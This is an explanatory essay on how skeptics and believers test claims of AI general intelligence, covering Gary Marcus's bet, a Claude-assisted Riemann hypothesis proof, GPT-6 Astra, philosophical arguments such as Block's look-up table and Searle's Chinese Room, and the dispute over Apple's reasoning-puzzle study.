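A panel that both men accept will decide. Its members may consult anyone, and they will judge whether each task is technically feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has attempted it. The terms allow some tailoring of a system to a task, but not ten completely separate systems.

On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten. Three days later he conceded that GPT-6 Astra might satisfy one or two.

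The video game task is arguably one of them. Astra worked out how to play the games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, usually in fewer moves than the median person. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But the task covers "almost any new video game", a much wider range than these results. ARC's games are small puzzles, and Slay the Spire is a published game that models may have read about in training.

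The books and screenplays look furthest off. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who generally expects rapid progress, wrote in *AI #196* that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

People already use chatbots for summaries, biographies, legal drafting and code, so for those tasks the judges will mostly have to decide how many mistakes to allow. The terms require "reliable" answers about novels and "reliably" bug-free code but don't give an error rate. Only the proof task sets one, by requiring a perfect score on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system with a 95% chance of converting each paper correctly would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time, so whether a machine counts as able to do a task can depend heavily on the error rate allowed.

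### Did Claude make a Nobel-caliber discovery?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that a day later the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of proven results, declared "full confidence" in the proof.

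Task 9 requires paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but judges who count it as science would have trouble denying that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is of that caliber. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people had singled out this problem for three decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

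It is less clear whether the proof is paradigm-shifting. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but says it runs to 250,000 pages and, as far as he has heard, has introduced no new techniques or concepts. He wrote this two days after the announcement, which is early to judge. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean code to 76,000 lines. A shorter proof may be easier to learn from.

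The claim fails the requirement about human involvement. Marcus says that Alpöge guided the work over several months. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compares Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* adds that he does not yet fully understand the mathematics. But he chose the direction, and months of an expert's time is not "little or no" involvement. That time may also exceed the ten person-weeks in the terms.

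Marcus also objects that Claude relied on Lean and Mathlib. That should not matter under the terms of the bet, which forbid reviews for the movie task and stitched-together libraries for the coding task, but forbid no tools for discoveries. Human mathematicians also build on other people's theorems. Marcus's objection does support a different claim, that the same method may not work in business or biology, where no program can check an answer.

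He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which relied on brute force and did not generalize to much else. The comparison fits the method better than it fits Claude, which, unlike Deep Blue, also holds conversations and writes software.

Marcus's article does not mention the bet, but the terms he signed in 2024 would still let him deny that Claude has done task 9. Brundage's side could also point to other results. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026, using about three hours of computing per question on average. That suggests less human guidance than the Riemann proof needed, though the problems are less famous. If an AI reached a result as important as the Riemann proof with that little computing and no mathematician directing it, the judges would have little to argue about except whether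 mathematics is a science. AI companies have until the end of 2027 to produce such a result.

Some skeptics handled the Riemann proof much worse than Marcus did. Singal writes that a self-described physics graduate student claimed on the first day to have found a potentially fatal flaw, and kept insisting on it after the Lean and Mathlib organizations endorsed the proof. Several accounts with large followings spread her claim.

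### Other bets and a reversal

The economist Bryan Caplan changed his mind about AI before any AI had met the terms of his bet. In January 2023, ChatGPT earned a D on his labor economics midterm, and he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. That March, GPT-4 earned an A on the same midterm. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, and that GPT-4 was the wolf. One exam could not decide the bet, but he had written and graded it himself, so he could hardly dispute the result. The bet was only about exams, though, and someone could lose it and still deny that the machine understands economics.

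Barnett had earlier taken the skeptical side of a different bet. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that at most one of a list of milestones would be reached before 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large set of exam questions. By February 2025, traders in the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning.

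Believers can also misjudge whether a machine has met a condition. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader that within three years image generators would correctly draw scenes such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The program needed to get three of five such prompts right, with ten attempts at each. Three months later Alexander declared victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. This seemingly minor change altered the scenes the two had agreed on, and Alexander had approved it himself even though he stood to win. He withdrew the claim after readers objected, then declared victory again in 2025 with pictures from a newer OpenAI model.

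In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They wrote detailed rules to try to prevent disputes over the result. Each of three judges must question the machine and three human volunteers for two hours apiece. The games that GPT-4.5 won in 2025 lasted five minutes, so Kapor can refuse to count them as a pass under terms he agreed to more than twenty years earlier.

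Official statistics can settle a bet without a panel, but only if the bet is about something other than intelligence. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. This bet would be far easier to settle than one on whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar, but an intelligent machine might never produce such growth.

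Whether a prediction has failed can also be unclear to a forecaster who has no motive to dispute it. When Cotra (2026) graded her own AI forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026*, she first decided that events had refuted her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She was willing to concede, but on closer inspection she found the case less clear than she had assumed.

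A skeptic can respond to evidence without having specified it in advance, as Hofstadter did in his largest change of mind. In 2022 he was still publishing absurd questions to which GPT-3 had given serious answers. In a podcast interview a year later, he said that the progress of systems like GPT-4 had undermined some of his core beliefs. He had thought machines that could rival human thought were very far off, but he now feared that they would soon surpass people.

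### What critics said about GPT-6 Astra

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports.

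*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published on launch day, called the model impressive and apparently a genuine advance. Marcus said its ARC results did not prove AGI and that the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and complained that enthusiasts had received early access while skeptics had not.

Most of this matches what he had said before. His 2022 definition already included reliability, and none of his lists made an ARC score sufficient. But he has never said how robust a system must be, so he could repeat the demand after any success.

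Marcus has moved on another point, whether AI systems have models of the world. In 2022 Alexander pointed out that new models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus granted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but said he saw no reason to think they had overcome their underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*). In 2026 he accepted that Astra builds and uses symbolic models of the world in some of its most impressive work, to an unknown extent.

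Marcus presents this as a vindication, and it may be one, since he had long argued that AI needs such models. But in 2022 he had also argued that researchers would have to move past their heavy dependence on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. If Astra acquired its world models mainly through more of that training, he was wrong about how to get them, even though he was right that AI needed them. Marcus himself says that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so it is too early for him to claim full vindication.

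Two Australian researchers gave different answers in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a loose prediction, because he named no task or deadline, and a long enough search will turn up some odd failure in almost any system. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said she doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports suspending judgment, since without a good enough definition nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

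OpenAI was no more precise. Its charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman pointed to Astra's speed at operating a computer and its ARC score, but neither shows that Astra meets this definition. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting it was "sort of" here.

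### Must a skeptic name a condition?

Walsh also said that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". Skeptics have reason to agree, since Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern knew the field well and their Winograd schemas still turned out to be a poor test. A skeptic today might reasonably expect to do no better. Once she names a test, AI companies can also train their models on similar problems. She may prefer to wait and judge by everything the machines do and fail to do, much as Hofstadter did in 2023.

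Critics reply that such a skeptic has committed to nothing. She can reject each new result for a reason that sounds sensible at the time, and nobody, including her, could tell whether she was being careful or stubborn.

Skeptics have good reason not to promise that one success will be enough to change their minds, since past tests have turned out to be bad, but this is a much weaker reason not to say what they expect machines to fail at. Someone who confidently denies that LLMs are generally intelligent presumably expects them to fail at some tasks, and can name those tasks and a date by which machines still won't do them. Marcus did this in his 2022 list. If a machine does one of those things in 2029, he will not have to call it intelligent, but he will have to admit that a prediction failed and explain why. A skeptic who is merely unsure has fewer predictions to make and less obligation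 to make them. The same standard applies to Brockman, who could say which failures would persuade him that AGI has not arrived.

Naming a test that turns out to be bad is also less harmful than the argument for waiting suggests. Because Levesque and his colleagues had committed in print to the view that a machine would need common sense to resolve pronouns, researchers learned that it could do so without much.

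## Could any behavior be enough to show intelligence?

Some skeptics hold that no behavior would be enough to show that a machine is intelligent, so they cannot name a test that would satisfy them. Their critics reply that people can judge one another's intelligence only by behavior, so refusing to accept the same evidence from machines is bias.

### The same standard for people and machines

In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, and two people could each believe that the other doesn't think. To avoid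 arguing about this forever, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

People politely assume that other people think, and Turing wanted machines to be able to earn the same courtesy by answering questions. Examiners already use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine that writes sonnets whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering this way.

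In passages quoted on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues make the same argument about LLMs. They say we judge whether other people understand by their conversation and problem-solving, not by looking inside their heads, and that although no single test is decisive, the evidence accumulates. The highest of their three grades of evidence is revolutionary discovery. Hardly anyone achieves that, so a skeptic who demands it of machines would have to deny general intelligence to nearly everyone.

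Chen and colleagues use the same comparison against other objections. They argue that an alien we knew only by radio could be intelligent, so LLMs' lack of a body doesn't rule out intelligence. Nor does acting only when asked, since an oracle that answered every question correctly but never spoke first could also be intelligent. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, found their position inconsistent because they define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, yet call it human-centered bias to include the tasks that need a body.

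The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that the question probably has no single answer, because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities. Even a fair comparison could then favor machines on some abilities and people on others.

As the argument from equal standards implies, skeptics who ask more of a machine than of a person need to give a reason for the difference. Several philosophers have offered one.

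### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behavior alone can't make a system intelligent. He first improved on the Turing test by removing the judge, since people are easy to fool. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, a program he had written. Block instead assumed that someone had defined a "sensible" reply, so conversational intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

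He then described a machine that has this capacity:

1. Choose a length for the conversation, such as an hour. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. Programmers list every possible conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
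3. They store the whole list in the machine.
4. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence.
5. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything so far, picks one and again prints the next sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to everything, but it only matches and copies. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they don't show how well he can play.

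Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He denies that this is prejudice in favor of humans. He rules out only certain ways of producing behavior, so he allows that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent.

Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible 100-word replies is

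20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰

and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but leaving them out hardly helps. If only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹³⁰ would remain. Block's own rough figure for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, which assumes 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each.

The size of the table doesn't matter to Block's argument, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. A defender could amend the definition to require that the machine produce sensible replies without storing so many possibilities. But the amended definition would refer to what goes on inside the machine, so the defender would be conceding Block's point.

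The argument shows that intelligent behavior doesn't guarantee intelligence, but behavior can still be evidence of it. Doctors reasonably treat a fever as a sign of infection, even though a fever doesn't guarantee one. Whether behavior counts as evidence depends on which explanations are realistic, and the table is too large to explain the behavior of anything we will ever meet. An LLM with a trillion internal numbers is more than 400 orders of magnitude smaller than the table, so it must produce its replies in some other way.

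Block also describes a simpler machine that could pass for intelligent by combining a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He thinks it might talk as well as most people, since people also get bored and misread things. This is a more realistic worry about chatbots. Testers can address it by setting problems that no stored answer covers, and on such problems Block's reason for crediting the programmers also fails. For example, no proof of the Riemann hypothesis was known before Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it, so Claude could not simply have replayed one. Block allowed for this. He expected that if anyone ever built an intelligent machine, it would have general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he said its intelligence would then be its own.

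### The Chinese Room and fool's gold

The philosopher John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) applies to every computer program, including programs that learn.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People pass in Chinese writing, and he follows an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass back, based only on the symbols' shapes. The replies are so good that Chinese speakers outside think a native speaker wrote them, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

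According to the *systems reply*, the whole system of Searle, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though Searle himself doesn't. He is only one part of the system, much as a processor is one part of a computer. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the systems reply answer that the memorized program might produce a second mind in Searle's head, one that understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle thought the only reason to believe in this second mind was that it gave the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the question at issue. He had a point, but his own case rests on the intuition that nothing in the room understands. It isn't clear how far to trust that intuition, because few people have reliable intuitions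 about calculations as long as those an LLM requires. An LLM with 100 billion internal numbers needs roughly 200 billion arithmetical steps for each word, so a person doing one step a second would take more than 6,000 years to produce one word.

The thought experiment also concerns understanding, which some definitions of intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's, do not require. But it is still a serious problem for Chen and colleagues. They say that having a model of the world requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and Searle could answer such questions from the rulebook too. Ali Hasan, another commenter on Daily Nous, noted that their claim conflicts with Searle's argument and that they don't address the conflict.

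Feser argues that programs respond only to the form of symbols and never to their meaning. He objects to Chen and colleagues by comparing simulated intelligence to fool's gold. Pyrite would not become gold by looking more like it, and he thinks a simulation of intelligence would not become real intelligence by behaving more like a human.

The comparison is fair up to a point. Block, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, similarly argues that a thing can have all the usual signs of a kind without belonging to it. But long before chemists knew about atoms, prospectors could tell pyrite from gold by testing how the material behaved when scratched or hit with a hammer. Looking at a rock is a weak test, and these stronger tests of behavior gave better evidence.

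Chemists also now know that what makes something gold is having 79 protons in each atom. Nobody has found anything so definite for intelligence. Feser proposes the grasp of abstract concepts, but people ordinarily judge whether someone grasps a concept by what that person says and does with it. If he wants to deny that a machine grasps concepts no matter what it says and does, he has to rely on his argument about form and meaning, not on the comparison with gold.

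### If machines surpassed every human ability

In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher best known for defending intelligent design, calls AGI an idol that leads people to worship technology at the expense of their humanity and of God. He then imagines an AGI that "clearly exceeds every human capability" and asks whether it would still be an idol or would become a fact that everyone had to accept. He compares this to asking whether members of a cult that worshipped superior aliens would still be idolaters if the aliens landed.

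Dembski does not answer this question. He calls these possibilities intriguing but says the evidence for taking them seriously is lacking. At the time, he thought recent advances in AI were confined to particular fields, such as generating text, driving and playing games. Such advances can extend to other fields, so his reason for setting the question aside may not always hold.

Yet Dembski's position is easier to refute with evidence than Feser's or Searle's. He defines AGI as a machine that matches and then exceeds all human cognitive ability, and he says it will remain science fiction forever because the human mind is not a mechanical device. This implies a limit on what machines will ever do, so a machine that surpassed people at everything would prove him wrong, but it would not refute Searle's or Feser's arguments. Dembski declines to say how he would respond to such a machine.

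He also accuses believers of relying on faith, comparing them to sects that keep explaining why the end of the world is late. His example is Ray Kurzweil, who followed *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The titles alone don't support the accusation, because Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test had set a fixed date of 2029, so "nearer" could mean that less time remained until then.

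### Does it matter how the system was made?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, rejects the charge that skeptics use a double standard. He says we call other people intelligent because we think they produce their behavior in much the same way as we do. Knowing that an answer came from a human brain, with no phone to consult, is part of the evidence, and it is missing when the answer comes from a computer. A skeptic who draws different conclusions in the two cases may be applying the same standard to different evidence.

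Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes and that some of the fakes might be in the shop. He would more readily credit a living alien with intelligence, even one made of silicon, because it had presumably evolved somewhat as we did and no team of engineers had built it.

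In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that engineers built LLMs to produce language that looks like the work of a thinking person. He calls it circular to build a system with certain tests in mind and then use the same tests to judge it.

Both are right about ordinary conversation. A system trained on vast amounts of human writing will sound human whether or not it is intelligent, so sounding human is weaker evidence of intelligence in such a system than it would be in an alien. But training a model to imitate people does much less to explain how it could solve a problem that no person had solved. Similarly, the shopper who suspects that an apple is fake should stop suspecting it if it ripens and its seeds grow into apple trees.

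Another commenter asked Maudlin whether a machine that worked very differently from people could ever perform well enough for him to call it intelligent on that basis alone. He said no, and that the look-up table proves it. But the table proves only that output never guarantees intelligence. His point about origins shows that a machine has to do more than a person to be equally convincing, but it gives no reason to think that no amount would be enough. He also says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output need not be larger than the visible universe. That assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

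In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) describes a different asymmetry. We don't fully understand how human minds produce behavior, he says, but we know that LLMs do it through the statistical optimization of word prediction. He argues that this mechanism already explains their behavior, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He doesn't think AGI is impossible, but to establish it, he would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its cognitive behavior.

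Taken literally, this standard is one no computer could meet, because a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. The standard would also make human intelligence depend on our ignorance of how the brain works, since neuroscientists may one day explain human behavior just as fully. Vannacci could answer that people are intelligent however their behavior is explained, because the concept of intelligence comes from them. But then a full explanation of something's behavior doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. A more generous reading is that "word prediction" is a coarse description, and that signs of reasoning inside the model that this description leaves out would persuade him. Researchers who study the inner workings of models could look for those signs.

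Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues had already replied to arguments of this kind in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). Two of the four authors work at Google, which makes LLMs. The paper starts from a case like Turing's, in which you have corresponded with a pen pal for a lifetime and take it for granted that the pen pal has a mind. They argue that learning the pen pal was a machine would not by itself be a good reason to change your view, though other discoveries might be.

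They then divide arguments from origin into two types. Some people, like Vannacci, argue that the way an LLM works makes any talk of thinking unnecessary. This argument succeeds only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one and is better.

A mechanical explanation of a behavior often doesn't compete with an explanation in terms of beliefs or reasoning. A person's remark can be explained by the activity of their brain cells and also by what they believe, and most people accept both explanations. Anyone who thinks LLMs are different has to say why. Training a model to predict words doesn't rule out reasoning either. The next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is easier to predict for a system that can draw the inference.

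The mechanical explanation may also be the worse one, because "it predicts the next word" fits any output and so gives no idea of which problems a model will get right. But the claim that a model can work out what people believe implies that it should do well on many different tasks about beliefs, which researchers can check.

Some skeptics also argue that LLMs have the wrong kind of history to understand anything. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued that text from LLMs expresses no intention to communicate, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it predict what they write. They add that nobody knows enough about minds to say which histories are necessary for understanding.

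They defend only the modest view that LLMs can have beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, and do not claim to have shown that LLMs think. They also accept that some arguments from origin work, since a model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. So they differ from Maudlin less than it first appears. They would treat a system that seems to have a mind as having one unless there is a special reason for doubt, and Maudlin thinks that building a system to imitate people is such a reason. He has the better case when the evidence is fluent conversation, but they have the better case when it is results that go beyond anything in the training data.

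### The reply in *Nature*

*Nature* also published a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In a post summarized in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (18 February 2026), Capraro said that completely different processes can produce the same behavior. The longer version of the reply gives the example of pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds could then do this with photographs they had never seen, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this doesn't show abstract or flexible thought.

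They are probably right about the pigeons, but people usually think so because pigeons fail at so much else, which is also evidence from behavior. That supports testing a machine more widely, but it doesn't show that behavior could never be enough. Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't really claim that it couldn't. Their case is mostly about things LLMs did badly in February 2026, and later results are relevant to several of them.

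| Shortfall named in February 2026 | Results since then | How the objection stands |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs struggle with long chains of reasoning | Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in millions of lines of computer-checked code | Overtaken in mathematics, though an expert guided the work |
| Their proofs recombine known techniques, and some of the problems were merely obscure | The Riemann hypothesis was among the most famous open problems, but Marcus had heard of no new technique in the proof | The point about obscurity has failed, the point about novelty is undecided |
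| They don't transfer skills reliably to unfamiliar tasks | GPT-6 Astra worked out uninstructed games, usually in fewer moves than the median person | Much weaker, though the games have fixed rules and clear goals |
| They depend on people to set up tasks and correct the results | OpenAI's solutions to 90 open problems took about three hours of computing each, but Alpöge spent months guiding Claude | Weaker, but still partly true |
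| They lack persistent goals | Astra worked out the goal of each game for itself, but only after people had started the game | Stands |
| They are unreliable under uncertainty and sensitive to how people word a request | None of these results tests this directly | Undecided |

Astra also did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Whether that counts as dependence on people is debatable, since the software gave no hints about the games.

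The last row is the hardest to settle with spectacular successes. A computer can check a proof no matter how many mistakes the model made while finding it, so a correct proof is weak evidence of how often the model is wrong when nobody can check it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' example of overconfident verdicts on news sources raises the same worry.

Whether the lack of persistent goals matters depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Chen and colleagues would say it doesn't matter, citing their oracle, which they consider intelligent although it never acts unprompted. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, objected that they simply assume general intelligence doesn't require forming new goals in response to new situations, when it plausibly does.

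### Is an in-principle objection a matter of faith?

Searle and Feser make philosophical arguments, so a critic can challenge their reasoning without waiting for a new machine. For instance, a critic could ask whether brain cells would also fail Feser's test. Citing another benchmark record does not address either argument.

How a person responds to such criticism is better evidence of faith than the conclusion he defends. Searle revised his thought experiment to answer the systems reply. Block answered a long series of objections, one of which asked what he would say if people turned out to work like his look-up machine. He wasn't sure, but he allowed that he might then have to call the machine intelligent. Neither man was protecting his belief from all criticism, as someone would be if he kept his conclusion after every step of his argument had been refuted.

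Turing thought critics who relied on mathematical limits to what machines can do would mostly accept his imitation game as a basis for discussion. Those who objected on theological grounds, or because thinking machines would be too dreadful, "would probably not be interested in any criteria". He still answered the theologians in their own terms, arguing that an all-powerful God could give a machine a soul if He saw fit.

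Believers in AI intelligence can also rely on a thesis that no experiment could confirm, such as the claim that whatever behaves intelligently *is* intelligent. Anyone who holds this view also has to explain why Block's machine is not a counterexample. Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behavior is good evidence of intelligence.

In-principle skeptics hold that no performance could show that a machine is intelligent. Experiments can't refute this view, but it also implies that a machine's lack of intelligence gives no reason to expect it to perform poorly. To get from "programs understand nothing" to "programs will never do original mathematics", a skeptic must also claim that original mathematics requires understanding. That claim is open to evidence, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made it harder to defend.

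## Can failures or internal workings settle what test scores cannot?

A skeptic who thinks that machines get right answers by the wrong kind of process needs evidence about that process, and mistakes can supply some. A pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is evidently adding the numerators and adding the denominators, which a test score alone would not reveal. Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model in far more detail than anyone can yet examine a living brain.

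### Having an ability and showing it

*Competence* is having an ability, and *performance* is what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous. A speaker who gets lost halfway through a long sentence still knows the grammar of the language. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme case of a person who can't read a page because something blocks their view, but who hasn't lost the ability to read.

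The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Image-recognition programs sometimes make mistakes that no person would, and critics took these as signs that the programs work nothing like human vision. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Firestone replied that some of these failures may come from the test conditions. He asked for "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines face similar constraints.

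Unfair test conditions can create an apparent difference between people and machines. Earlier researchers had found that people suddenly stop recognizing an object when a photograph is cropped slightly too far, while a machine's accuracy fell much less. But they had chosen the crops to suit people. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, 2021) chose crops for the machine in the same way, they no longer found the difference.

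The side demands of a task can also hide what a language model can do, as Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed in work cited in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. For instance, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical also tests whether it can handle questions about grammar. Comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct and an incorrect version of the sentence avoids that demand.

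Believers can misuse the distinction between competence and performance to dismiss any failure, and skeptics can misuse it to dismiss any success. Anyone who explains away a result this way should identify what hindered or helped the model, then test the model again without it. If the model has the ability, it should succeed once the obstacle is gone.

### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple started the best-known dispute of this kind in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, using four puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. A program checked every move, and the researchers analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

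In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

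On easy puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Long reasoning helped on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks and began to fail at around eight. It couldn't solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for longer ones.

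When the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point, even though following a procedure should be much easier than inventing one. Of the results, this is the most direct evidence about how the models work.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the failures were not the models' fault. He says Claude Opus largely wrote the comment. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen also argued that large Hanoi puzzles run into output limits. Each move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models write in), so a model limited to 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Some models wrote that they were stopping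 early to keep the answer short.

He then removed the obstacle by asking several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always produced a correct one. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Even with more trials, the models could be reproducing the program from memory, because it is a textbook exercise.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. Their revised paper drops Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they point out that output limits can't explain the remaining failures. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the models reached their output limit. He attributes it to the models stopping too soon, but that doesn't explain an illegal move at around move 40.

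In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of its answers could hardly matter, and it still struggled at around eight disks. It did far better on solvable River Crossing puzzles than Apple's results suggest. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

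Each side was therefore right about one puzzle. The River Crossing collapse at large sizes came from a faulty test, while the Hanoi collapse was real for the 2025 models.

### Slips or a failure to reason?

Even a real collapse in performance can have more than one explanation. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated planning from execution by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Models still failed when the task was long enough, and they made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Letting the models reason before each answer reduced this second effect. Sinha and colleagues conclude that such failures come from errors in carrying out a plan, not from an inability to reason.

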